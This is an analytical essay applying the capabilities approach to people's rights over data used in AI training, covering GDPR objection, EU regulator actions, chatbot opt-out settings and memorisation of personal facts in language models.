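She also separates internal capabilities from combined ones. An internal capability is a person's developed ability, such as the ability to read, argue or judge a risk. A combined capability is that ability together with the outside conditions that let the person use it. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes the capabilities on her list as "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". A woman who can argue well about politics, but would go to prison for doing so, has only the internal capability.

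A leaflet about the GDPR, or a course in Dutch, would give Marius an internal capability. But he would still lack the combined capability, which Nussbaum thinks governments owe people, as long as the supervisor reads the forms. Even a fully successful privacy literacy campaign can therefore leave people unable to refuse.

Nussbaum's list of central capabilities does not include control over data, and the closest item is the tenth, control over one's environment. Its political part is the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life, which could include choices about how public bodies use AI. Its material part covers holding property, seeking work on equal terms, and freedom from unwarranted search and seizure. That freedom protects privacy, but mostly against officials who enter homes and take papers. Anyone extending it to a staffing agency's AI model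 would have to argue that such systems are now as much a part of people's environment as land and workplaces are.

It may be easier to treat control over data as a condition for other items. A guess that Ilse has multiple sclerosis could lead a recruiter to reject her, which would affect her chance to seek work on equal terms and her protection against discrimination. But if control over data matters only because it protects those items, another measure might protect them just as well. A ban on health guesses in recruitment would help Ilse even if she never sent a request.

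The threshold also separates serious cases from slight ones. A crawler that copies the running club's photograph does not obviously push anyone below the level of a dignified life, but a score that keeps someone out of work for a year might. Nussbaum's theory therefore supports strong protection in employment, health care and public benefits, but gives much weaker support for letting people veto every use of their data.

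Both thinkers connect capabilities with human rights. In a later essay, *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen considers whether human rights can be understood as entitlements to certain basic capabilities. Nussbaum writes in an article for the Carnegie Council that her list could guide constitutional guarantees. If a data right is an entitlement of this kind, a legislature that gives Marius a legal right to object must also make sure he has the opportunity to use it.

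### Two applications to data

Linnet Taylor's *What Is Data Justice?* (2017) draws on Sen and Nussbaum to propose a framework with three pillars, each of which joins a freedom to take part with a freedom from harm. Visibility covers privacy and being represented in data when that helps a person. Engagement with technology covers sharing in the benefits of data and being free to choose which technologies to use, if any. Non-discrimination covers being able to challenge bias in a system and not suffering from it.

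The framework covers complaints that a right to refuse cannot address. Marius may be too visible to the agency, which keeps all his messages, and not visible enough to a speech recognition system trained on few people with his accent. He can't disengage from the app, because the agency offers shifts only through it. Taylor discusses Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, where people may have to be visible to the state to receive support, and where the technology works less well for some of the poorest people.

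The pillars can also conflict. To find out whether its model treats Romanian workers worse, the agency would have to record who is Romanian, which would make those workers more visible. Taylor does not rank the pillars or set a minimum level for each, so a regulator would have to do both. Other data justice scholars put more weight on social structure. In *Data Justice for Development* (2018), Richard Heeks and Jaco Renken argue for attention to the institutions and relationships that produce unfair outcomes, as well as the rights and procedures that deal with them afterwards. In Marius's case, they would probably look first at why an agency can hire people one week at a time.

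The other application is aimed at engineers. *From Utility to Capability* (Das Chowdhury, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, 2022) is about privacy-enhancing technologies, such as encrypted messengers and browsers that hide who is using them. Developers usually test whether such a tool is easy to use, and if few people adopt it, they improve the interface. The paper proposes starting instead with the people who need protection and finding out what opportunities they have.

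Under the proposal, developers and the people concerned would first list the basic capabilities for a particular setting, such as being able to claim welfare benefits without unauthorised disclosure. They could start from Solove's four groups of privacy harm, which arise from collecting information, processing it, spreading it and intruding on people. They would then assess who can achieve these capabilities and what stops the others. In one example, two people lack the same functioning, anonymous communication on the internet, but one lives under an oppressive regime and the other in a liberal society. A tool that is enough for one of them may be useless or dangerous for the other.

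Das Chowdhury and colleagues want designers to also consider people who never use the system, such as older people whose data companies collect anyway. They also cite work with couples in which one partner has memory problems. These couples needed flexible safety settings that would not change their relationship.

The paper offers a research agenda but no finished tool or trial, so it can't show that designers who work this way get better results. Design can remove some obstacles, such as a form in the wrong language, but it can do less about power. An anonymous browser won't help Marius, because the agency has to know who he is to pay him.

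### Objections and replies

Liberal critics accuse the approach of paternalism. Rawls held that the state should distribute general-purpose resources fairly and leave people to pursue their own idea of a good life. To assess what people can do and be, officials need a view about which of these things are worthwhile. Sen replies that an equal distribution of resources is not neutral either, because people differ greatly in what they can do with the same resources, and it favours those who can do more. Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and let individuals choose their functionings. For example, a government should ensure that people can get enough to eat, but they may still choose to fast.

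Begon finds this reply incomplete. Nussbaum allows governments to promote some functionings directly, including health and dignity, and she would often stop adults from permanently signing away a major capability. The second exception could matter for AI because, if a developer can't readily remove someone's data from a trained model, agreeing to training is close to irreversible. On Nussbaum's reasoning, the law might then forbid contracts that give up every later chance to object. More fundamentally, Begon worries that a list of opportunities to do valuable things offers little to people who don't value those things or can't do them. She would redefine capabilities as opportunities to control central areas of one's life, whatever one then decides. For health data, this would mean protecting Ilse's power to publish her whole medical file as firmly as her power to hide it.

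The charge may also apply to Sen's more open version. He speaks of lives that people "have reason to value" and leaves the details to public discussion, but *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) argues that even this procedure assumes some view of what is good for people. The objection seems weak against most data rights, because making it easier to refuse AI training on one's data forces nobody to refuse. It seems stronger against outright bans, which also bind people who would have agreed to the use.

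Capability theorists also disagree about who should write the list. Sen thinks a philosopher's list ignores the role of democracy, and that the people concerned must choose the capabilities themselves through public reasoning. His critics answer that without a list nobody can say whether a society is doing well or badly. Nussbaum keeps her list general so that each society can fill in the details, and she asks citizens to accept it for political purposes only, whatever their religion or philosophy. Robeyns thinks Sen's critics are mistaken, because he offers a general approach and lists belong to particular applications of it. She proposes that anyone who draws up a list should state it openly, explain the method, fit it to the context, separate the ideal version from what is feasible now, and leave out nothing important.

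People also don't need to agree on everything. In an example of Sen's, four people give literacy a weight relative to health of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, but all of them prefer one unit of literacy with two of health to two of literacy with one of health. Citizens could disagree about how much privacy matters compared with convenience and still agree that nobody should have to risk their wages to object.

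The threshold raises a harder version of the problem. Nussbaum lets nations set their own thresholds, and *Nussbaum's political liberalism* objects that locally set thresholds can't separate just political orders from unjust ones. A country that expects very little of its companies could declare that all its citizens are above the threshold. The article suggests a single global threshold, but one for data seems a long way off while European and American privacy laws differ so widely. Nussbaum (2014) partly answers this objection by describing her list as aspirational and intentionally demanding, which discourages governments from setting the threshold at whatever they already achieve.

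Measurement may be the most serious practical difficulty. A capability set includes things that never happened, and Saith explains why these are hard to find out about. Researchers can survey people about what they would have done, but the answers are less reliable than answers about what they did. Researchers can count options, but a count would rate ten settings that change nothing above one that works. They can also judge a set by its best option alone. But if Ilse would leave her messages in anyway, that measure would show no loss to her when the agency abolished the objection form.

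Refined functionings can avoid some of these problems, because an interviewer can ask whether a person lacks something and whether they had any alternative. Saith cites a 1990 Belgian study by Erik Schokkaert and Luc Van Ootegem that used a questionnaire to collect data on 46 refined functionings. But such questions soon become personal, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that collecting so much detail about people's lives can itself seem invasive, which would be awkward for a theory used to defend privacy. For data rights, an inspector could avoid much of this problem by examining the process for exercising the right instead of the person. The inspector could ask how many languages the form is in, how long it takes, who reads it, and what happened to the people who sent it. The answers would show many of the obstacles, though not anyone's full capability set.

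Other critics think the approach focuses too much on individuals. Charles Gore argues that it values social arrangements only for what they do for each person, although some goods, such as a shared language or a political culture, don't belong to anyone in particular. Sen replies that these goods count, both as conditions for other capabilities and as parts of lives that people value. But he holds that their value depends on what the people concerned think of them after reflection.

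The economist Kaushik Basu argued in 1987 that what one person can do often depends on what others choose, and Robeyns accepts this. A teenager whose parents can pay for only one child's higher education has that opportunity only if no older sibling has already taken it. With data rights, other people's choices can also add to a person's options. If Marius objects alone, he stands out. If forty of his colleagues object in the same week, the supervisor can hardly punish them all without losing the night shift's staff, and [left out, safe] becomes a real option for each of them. An assessor who interviewed the workers one by one and assumed that no one else was objecting would miss this option.

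No individual right can protect people from a model's guesses about their health, so this safety is a functioning missing from everyone's capability set. The capabilities approach can still be used to identify the loss, because its test of a law is what people can do and be. Deciding who should fix it, and how, requires a separate account.

### People who say they don't care about privacy

Asked about the agency's model, Marius might say that he has nothing to hide and that the agency can do what it likes with his messages. Sen's example of the cheerful disabled man gives a reason to hesitate before accepting that answer, though a utilitarian might accept it. The man's contentment did not show whether he could get about. Sen later wrote that people's mental reactions often involve "compromises with a harsh reality", and named the landless labourer and the overworked servant among those who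 come to accept their circumstances. Philosophers call a desire that has been lowered to match what a person can expect to get an adaptive preference.

Saith's discussion helps to distinguish what Marius wants from what he values, either of which his shrug could hide. A poor and undernourished woman may stop desiring a more comfortable life, because desiring it is painful, and yet still value such a life when she reflects on it. Marius might likewise think, if he had time to consider it, that an employer shouldn't study his private messages, even though he has stopped wanting what he can't have. Or he may still want it but believe that nothing he does will make a difference, which is closer to resignation. Das Chowdhury and colleagues cite research that finds such feelings among people who face long policies and misleading consent screens.

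They use this to criticise the "privacy paradox", the observation that people say they value privacy but give their data away for very little. Some economists have inferred that people don't value privacy as much as they say. But a person who needs a service and can't get it on other terms reveals very little about their values by accepting. People also have good reasons for acting against their apparent interest. Sen's example is a wedding guest who would like the largest slice of cake but politely takes a smaller one.

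The opposite mistake is to treat everyone who is indifferent as a victim. Ilse might say exactly what Marius said and be right about herself. Her messages to the agency are mostly about invoices, she knows where the form is, and she would like the app to stop offering her jobs in Groningen. Telling her she has adapted to oppression would be insulting. It would also make the theory impossible to refute, because any satisfied person would count as further evidence of a problem. Sen gives satisfaction some weight but denies that it can be the sole measure of how someone is doing.

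The capability sets distinguish the two cases, though the words do not. Ilse is indifferent to an option she has, and Marius to one he lacks or can use only at some disadvantage to himself. A fair test would be to give him the form in Romanian, keep the supervisor out of it and ask again after a few months. If he still leaves his messages in, there is good reason to believe him. The test still wouldn't be conclusive, because preferences can take years to adjust to new opportunities, and Nussbaum expects people to value things like literacy and free speech more once they have experienced them.

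A legislator can require a safe and simple way to object without waiting for the result. If Marius truly doesn't care, he will ignore it and the agency will have spent a little money. But if he has adapted, he is stuck without it, and he will never report the problem himself.

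## Refusing the use of one's data for training

If Marius sends the objection form, the staffing agency has to either stop using his messages or show that it has an unusually strong reason to continue. But the agency should have passed a legal test before it trained anything, even if no worker ever objected.

### The test before training

A controller that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions, concerning purpose, necessity and balance. A guide to AI training by CIPL (2025), a privacy think tank that works with large companies, explains these conditions to data protection officers. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains how regulators should apply them to AI models. The Board adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). According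 to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*, this was the first time the DPC had requested such an opinion.

1. Purpose: the controller's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, as can detecting fraud.
2. Necessity: the training must serve that interest, and no less intrusive method may be available that would serve it as well. A developer that could reach its goal without personal data fails here.
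3. Balance: the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest. Regulators look at how sensitive the data is, what could happen to people as a result, and what they could reasonably expect.

The agency might well fail the second condition. It wants to predict who will accept a shift, and each worker's past shifts may predict that about as well as their private messages do. If so, the training is unlawful and Marius should not have needed the form.

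A chatbot developer has a better case on necessity, because it is hard to learn how people talk to a chatbot without examples. The developer's interests must then be balanced against those of the people whose data it uses. A page being public doesn't settle what those people could expect, and the Board tells regulators to consider whether people know that their data is online. Ilse posted her own résumé, but she may never have noticed the running club's photograph.

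A developer can strengthen its case for training on personal data by adding safeguards that go beyond its existing duties. The Board suggests leaving some time between collecting data and training on it, respecting websites that refuse crawlers, and letting people opt out beforehand without giving reasons. Granting every objection therefore also strengthens a developer's claim to use everyone else's data.

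The opinion doesn't approve any company's model. Each authority still has to weigh the facts, and it can fine a developer that fails the test or order it to delete the dataset or even the model. Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026) reports that the Board has since issued draft guidance on web scraping and anonymisation.

Under the GDPR, legitimate interests alone are not enough to justify using data about health, religion, ethnicity and several other special categories. A controller also needs an exception, such as explicit consent. Ilse's question about her numb hand is health data. A company that trains on millions of chats by default will almost certainly take in many similar questions, which makes this one of the weaker points in the industry's legal position.

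### What an objection does

Article 21 of the GDPR sets out the right to object, and other articles add duties around it. Together they work like this:

1. The controller must tell people about the right clearly, and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them.
2. A person can object at any time, on grounds that relate to their own situation. Only direct marketing lets them object without giving any.
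3. While the controller considers the objection, the person can demand that it store the data but otherwise leave it alone.
4. The controller must stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.
5. If it has no such grounds, the person can have the data erased. The controller must also tell anyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

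At the fourth step, the controller has to answer one person's reasons and carries the burden of proof, so passing the earlier balancing test, which dealt with people in general, is not enough. Developers would probably find this difficult, because one person's data makes so little difference to a model that a developer can hardly have a compelling need for Ilse's chats in particular. Article 21 concerns the person who objected, which weakens the reply that the model would suffer if everybody did.

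The right to refuse is much weaker after training. If a user objects once a model is finished, the developer has to remove the user's chats from the stored dataset and leave them out of the next training run. The finished model stays the same unless the developer also removes the chats' influence from it, which is a separate and harder problem. Later models may inherit some of that influence too, since developers often build a new model on an old one or train it on an old one's answers.

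People need to hear about training before it starts. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on European users' posts after complaints from noyb, an Austrian privacy group, and talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lawyers Kelly and O'Shea recount that X had already switched on data sharing for its chatbot Grok and added an opt-out only later. The DPC took X to the Irish High Court that August, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts.

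Meta revised its plan after the Board's opinion and set a new start date of 27 May 2025. Privacy Daily's *Irish DPC* (2025) lists the changes Meta made on the DPC's recommendation: clearer notices, an easier objection form, a longer notice period, and instructions for making old public posts private. Shortly before that date, an appeal court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an emergency ban, accepting in a preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. An objection in early May could keep a person's posts out of the first round of training, but anyone who first heard about the plan in July was probably too late.

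### How the Irish regulator supervises AI

In its September 2026 account of this work, the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reported dealing with companies over roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, and the products ranged from language models to facial recognition and age checks. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that, according to a deputy commissioner, AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers, and generative AI made up 79% of that, or about a fifth of the total.

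The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies bring a product to the regulator before launch. Most of these engagements ended with recommendations. The process can help users more than a fine would, since a fine normally comes after the training. But it depends on companies choosing to take part, and it takes place largely out of public view.

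Transparency was the most visible problem. In *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, Woollacott (2026) reports that it featured in 72% of the supervisors' decisions. Some controllers thought they had good reasons to say little, for example that fraudsters might evade a detection system if they knew how it worked. The DPC told controllers that informing people afterwards never makes up for failing to inform them beforehand. It also rejected notices that are hard to find or placed inside features people don't use.

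The report covers the right to object in a separate chapter of about two pages, after seven pages on the legal basis for training. Individual cases like Meta's show more clearly what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) expects in practice. *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* explains that LinkedIn had to notify its users, who could then refuse through a switch in their account settings or an objection form. The switch is more generous than Article 21 requires because users don't have to give reasons for refusing.

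These figures come from the regulator's own review of its work, and they show how many products it looked at, not how many people managed to refuse. Still, the DPC's recommendations changed the forms and notices of some of the world's largest companies before training began, which few individuals could have done by writing to them.

### Private messages reached through agents

In the autumn of 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) took up several companies' plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents reach when a user connects an email or messaging account. On 4 December, the DPC announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies, which it did not name, had committed not to do so. It called such training a serious intrusion on both users and non-users, and "not compliant with the GDPR".

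This case differs from the others because the connected mailbox contains letters from Ilse's sister, who had a right to object all along but no way of knowing there was anything to object to. Ilse could have refused for herself, but her permission did not extend to her sister. The commitments protect both of them without either having to act.

The commitments are not court judgments, so a company could still dispute the DPC's reading of the law, although the regulator has said it will take further action if necessary. The statement covers only training, so an agent may still read the sister's letters to answer Ilse's questions. The DPC has obtained commitments on health and other special category data from only some of the companies, and talks continue. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training and advised them to look up each company's policy, which leaves much of the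 remaining work to users.

Encryption gives a technical reason to draw a similar line. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, not the company that carries it. In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) point out that outsiders should be unable to learn anything about the content, including whether a message contains a particular word. A shared model trained on those messages would carry something derived from their content to everyone who uses it. Knodel and colleagues conclude that such training is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. An assistant that runs entirely on the user's own device may be compatible with it.

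### What the chatbot providers offer

For ordinary chats, refusing usually means finding a setting. In their review of six American providers, King and colleagues also compared the ways out, mostly as they stood in May 2025:

| Provider | Way to refuse training | How long it keeps ordinary chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None specified | Indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Setting | 30 days after a refusal, otherwise five years | Not allowed |
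| Google | Setting, though not clearly signposted | 18 months, adjustable to 3 or 36 | Trains on chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in |
| Meta | None specified | Indefinitely | Allowed; probably trains on their chats |
| Microsoft | Setting | For a limited time | Allowed; does not train on chats from logged-in minors |
| OpenAI | Setting | Indefinitely | Allowed; probably trains on their chats |

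The retention periods have exceptions. All six companies appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, and Google keeps chats for three years if human reviewers have read them. The age limits are also weaker than they appear, since Anthropic bans minors but doesn't check ages at sign-up.

Users need some knowledge to find the setting for refusing training. In 2025, OpenAI put it in ChatGPT's data controls under the name "Improve the model for everyone", which doesn't sound like a privacy choice. Anthropic and Microsoft put theirs in the privacy settings. Google tied the choice to saving activity, so people who refused training also lost their chat history. The written explanation may be no easier to find, because companies spread it over several documents. King and colleagues had to read six for OpenAI alone.

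The settings also differed in how they treated old chats. Microsoft promised to exclude past as well as future conversations from training, while OpenAI's opt-out applied to new conversations. Anthropic's applied to future training but not to a training run that had already begun, and none of the three changed a finished model.

In October 2026, EFF, an American digital rights group, still warned in its guide *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* that many AI tools collect people's interactions by default. It argued that people should always be able to opt out of training.

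Even a chat opt-out that worked perfectly would miss much of the data these companies use. Microsoft's policy also mentions training on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with its advertisements. Meta's mentions posts, photographs and captions. Ilse's résumé reached developers through a crawler, so no chatbot setting affects it. She would have to work out which developers might have it and write to each of them.

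### Meta's commercial terms

A dispute in October 2026 showed how quickly the range of data a company can use may widen. Meta announced new terms for business accounts that would let it use content from websites connected to those accounts to develop and train its products. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes the fury of artists and small business owners who depend on Instagram and Facebook. Meta postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November, then deleted the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. Cole notes that Meta could still use the material to develop those products, so the deletion may have changed less than it seemed to.

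People in the EU and the United Kingdom, which has its own version of the GDPR, could object to the use of their data for training. Two Instagram users posted instructions for doing so. They opened the privacy centre, chose to object, filled in a form asking for their reasons, and received an email approving the request. Approval seems to have come without argument, which fits the legal incentive to grant objections freely.

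Cole, whose accounts are based in the United States, then tried it. The options didn't appear when she browsed from an American location. When she used software that made her computer seem to be in London, she saw separate options for objecting to Meta's AI and to data from third parties. But when she chose the first, she got an error page stating that the form was only for people in certain regions. The same happened when she made her computer seem to be in Belgium. She wondered whether Meta decides who can use the form by where they created their account.

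Cole was not in Europe, so the test doesn't show that Meta denied anyone a right under the GDPR. If her guess is correct, however, someone who opened an account in Chicago and later moved to Rotterdam would have that right but might not get the form. Meta had already built the form, but people in places where the law did not require it, including the United States, couldn't use it.

The GDPR right to object covers less than some business owners wanted to protect. It applies to information about people, so an illustrator could object to the use of her name and biography but might need copyright law to protect her drawings. If a business owner links her website to Instagram, the page might include praise from named clients, whose names are also personal data and who have probably never read Meta's commercial terms.

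### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal included an Article 88c on the use of legitimate interests for AI, which would make the legal ground for training more secure. Member states first opposed it. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a compromise text of 15 April 2026 that explicitly rejected the article. By 21 October, member states had agreed on their own version, Article 88bis.

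Cornelißen explains that under that version, the balancing test would remain and the right to object would apply whatever legal ground the controller used. Training sets could contain special category data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Member states seem to want a weaker right to object than the Commission proposed. A paper from the Council of the EU, which represents them, describes the original article as including an "unconditional right to object". The October text refers to Article 21, under which a controller can still refuse if it has compelling grounds. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues convincingly that this reference gives people nothing new, because Article 21 applies anyway. Its broader claim that AI companies' interests would automatically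 prevail is less convincing because the text keeps the balancing test, though regulators might well read the new article as a signal to be lenient.

Another change could matter more to people who want to refuse. Data without names would no longer count as personal in the hands of a company that couldn't work out who the people were. A developer could then buy such a dataset without having to answer objections from the people in it. Those people would have to object to the seller before the sale.

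Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. The German complaints that Rudl and Cornelißen report mostly concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote reveals little about German views on AI training. Negotiations over a final text have to wait for the Parliament's position, due in February. According to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026), the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in early October.

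### Opt-in or opt-out

These negotiations reflect a disagreement about whether a company may train on the data of people who have neither agreed nor refused. An opt-out system allows this, while an opt-in system requires their consent first.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 300 would rather keep their chats out of training and 700 don't mind. Suppose also that only one in ten people in each group ever touches the setting. The two systems then give these results:

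- Opt-out: 30 people refuse and the company trains on the chats of 970. For 270 of them, this is against their wishes.
- Opt-in: 70 people agree and the company trains on their chats alone. It loses the chats of 630 people who wouldn't have minded.

Opt-out uses the chats of some unwilling people, while opt-in loses the chats of some willing ones. With these numbers, opt-in does less damage if using one unwilling person's chats is worse than losing those of about 2.3 willing people (630 divided by 270). Someone could reasonably prefer opt-out for chats about recipes but opt-in for chats about illness or debt.

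Supporters of opt-out argue that opt-in would lose valuable data, and that data from only 70 volunteers is skewed. EAIF (2026), an industry group, adds that legal uncertainty has led European companies to train their models outside the EU, which does not benefit the people in the data. It welcomed the Commission's article because the article would give an established practice more legal certainty while keeping the balancing test and the right to object. EAIF has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point about location is fair, because a strict rule protects nobody if developers can avoid it by training elsewhere.

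Supporters of opt-in reply that silence isn't agreement. King and colleagues object that companies train on consumers' chats without affirmative consent, while business customers get privacy by default. The companies can evidently run a service without training on chats, since they do so for customers with more bargaining power. noyb also argues that a general permission to use personal data would help the largest American companies far more than their European rivals, because the American companies have collected such data for decades.

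The capabilities approach also favours opt-in for data that companies get directly from their users, because opt-in moves the work from the person to the company. The company has to explain its request well enough for users to agree, so it has a strong reason to translate the consent form and make the opt-in button easy to find.

Opt-in is much harder to apply to scraped data. A developer has no contact details for most of the people on a billion web pages, so a duty to ask them would come close to a ban. But an opt-out is hardly more realistic for someone who doesn't know that a crawler copied their page. For this data, the real decision is whether developers may use it at all, and on what conditions. Calling this an opt-out makes it sound as though the people concerned make that decision.

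Asking for consent also doesn't guarantee that the consent is meaningful. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI assistants in encrypted messaging stay off until users turn them on, but add that companies must consider how specific the choice is, how easily people can change it later, and how to handle groups. If one member of a family chat turns on an assistant that reads the conversation, the others haven't agreed to anything. Consent has the same timing problem, because people can withdraw it at any time but withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.

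Workers' consent may not be valid under the GDPR, which requires people to give it freely, because regulators doubt that workers can do so when their employer is asking. If the agency replaced its objection form with a box marked "I agree", Marius would probably tick it, for the same reason that he never sent the form. A rule that stopped employers from training AI on workers' private messages would protect him without his having to say anything to his supervisor.

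## Access, correction and deletion after a model is trained

People who learn about training too late to object can still use their GDPR rights to see their data, correct it and have it deleted. These rights suit a database better than a trained model, which has no entry for each person. If Ilse writes to the jobs site, an employee can search its database for her name, send her a copy of her entry, correct a wrong date or delete the entry.

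### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, and rules for calculating with them. Software first cuts text into short pieces called tokens. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2024) gives the example of the name Mia Müller, which becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely next time. A sentence about Ilse changes a huge number of weights slightly, and countless other sentences change the same weights.

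Models can reproduce some of their training data, which researchers call memorisation. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. Larger models memorise more, and text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be memorised. Developers can't aim to eliminate memorisation, because models need it to state facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location.

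*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) compares this with search engines. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask Google to remove particular pages from the results for their name, and Google receives requests covering about 47,000 web addresses a month. Each request identifies a page, so Google knows which index entry to change. Ilse has no address to give an AI developer, and the developer usually doesn't know whether the model retained anything about her, or which weights hold it.

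### Testing what a model retained about someone

Staufer, a computer scientist at TU Berlin, designed a test for named individuals. It works roughly like this:

1. Take a true fact about a person from Wikidata, a public database, and write it as a sentence, such as "Ilse's occupation is bookkeeper". Add ten paraphrases.
2. Make 100 false versions of each sentence with answers taken from other people, such as "nurse" or "carpenter".
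3. Measure how likely the model rates each version.
4. Repeat this with lookalike names, to correct for what a name suggests by itself.
5. Check whether the true answer comes first.

The measure in the third step is the negative log-likelihood:

NLL(h, v) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here h is the person, v is the proposed answer, and p is the probability that the model gives each token wₜ after the tokens before it. A low total means that the model rates the sentence as likely. The score for an answer is then:

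s(h, v) = average NLL(h̃, v) − NLL(h, v)

The symbol h̃ stands for the lookalike names. The published formula also compares the person with a generic "this person", but that term cancels out at the setting Staufer used. Suppose "bookkeeper" gets a total of 12 with Ilse's name and an average of 15 with the lookalikes, so its score is 3. If "nurse" gets 13 and 13.5, its score is 0.5. "Bookkeeper" ranks first if no other answer scores above 3.

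The dataset covers 243 kinds of fact. Staufer tested 15 models on five of them (occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender) for 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The models came from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and had between 410 million and 70 billion parameters.

In one of them, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the memorisation rate was 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. A fact counted as memorised only if the true answer ranked first in all eleven wordings. When one wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. A random ranking would put the true answer first at least once in eleven tries only about 10% of the time, so chance explains little of that result. Staufer suggests that the more lenient count may be the legally relevant one, because the GDPR concerns what someone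 could reasonably retrieve.

Larger models tended to favour the right answers by a wider margin, but they did not always memorise more of the facts. One Mistral model with 24 billion weights memorised unexpectedly little, possibly because its developer had filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

Even the lesser-known people were in Wikidata, which Ilse is not, so the rates for someone like her could be much lower. The prompts were also all in English. The test only works on facts the tester already has, so to answer Ilse's access request this way, a developer would first have to ask her for the information she was worried about.

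### Does a model contain personal data?

Whether a developer has to search the model at all depends on an unresolved legal question. In July 2024, the Hamburg commissioner, a German regulator, argued that language models contain no personal data:

1. Personal data has to relate to a particular person. The EU's Court of Justice has found such a link in things like exam answers and vehicle identification numbers.
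2. A model contains only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. That "ller" often follows "Mü" is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller.
3. A model's answers are new text, so a match with the training data may be a coincidence.
4. Researchers have extracted training data, but mostly through attacks that take a disproportionate effort and may be illegal. The court disregards such means of identifying people.

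Denmark's regulator had reached the same conclusion, comparing a model to a statistical report, which gives results without the individual records behind them.

Nolte and colleagues reply that the format of information makes no legal difference. A JPEG photograph is also a series of numbers, but it is still personal data if software can turn it back into a recognisable face. They compare training to making a ZIP file, which is smaller than the original but keeps the essential details. This overstates how much a model can restore, which is only some of its training data, whereas a ZIP file restores everything. But a statistical report is a poor comparison too, because it normally can't produce a named person's date of birth.

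The third point looks weak after Staufer's results, which coincidence can't explain. On the fourth, the commissioner discusses an attack whose 25 million queries cost only $200, and answers that this figure excludes the researchers' expertise and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. That is a fair point about a stranger who wants to know whether an address is real, but Ilse and her former boyfriend can both recognise her address without any training data.

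The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains when data counts as anonymous in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which also weakens the fourth point. Under the draft, a company that lacks the skill to identify people may still hold personal data if it could easily hire someone who has that skill. Illegal methods of identification also count where there is good evidence that somebody is likely to use them.

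The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a blanket answer on whether AI models contain personal data. Some clearly do, such as a model that imitates a particular person's voice. Regulators have to assess the rest case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data from the weights or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The developer has to supply the evidence, and a model that reveals a few people's details fails the test even if it retained nothing about millions of others.

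Nolte and colleagues call this a very high bar. Other German regulators seem closer to the Board than to Hamburg. The federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), warned that models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Baden-Württemberg's regulator accepts that numbers encoding data can identify people, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*.

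*Language models with and without personal data* (2024), from the law firm VISCHER, argues instead that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the results. Similarly, under the Board's draft on anonymisation, the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. A developer that still has its training data can identify far more people than a dentist who uses the model to draft appointment letters. Ilse might then have rights over the model against the developer but not against the dentist.

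### What each answer means for the three rights

| Right | If the model contains no personal data | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer searches its training data, logs and outputs | It must also find out what the model retained |
| Correction | It corrects what the system tells people | It must also correct the model |
| Erasure | It deletes records and stops unlawful outputs | It must also remove the data from the model |

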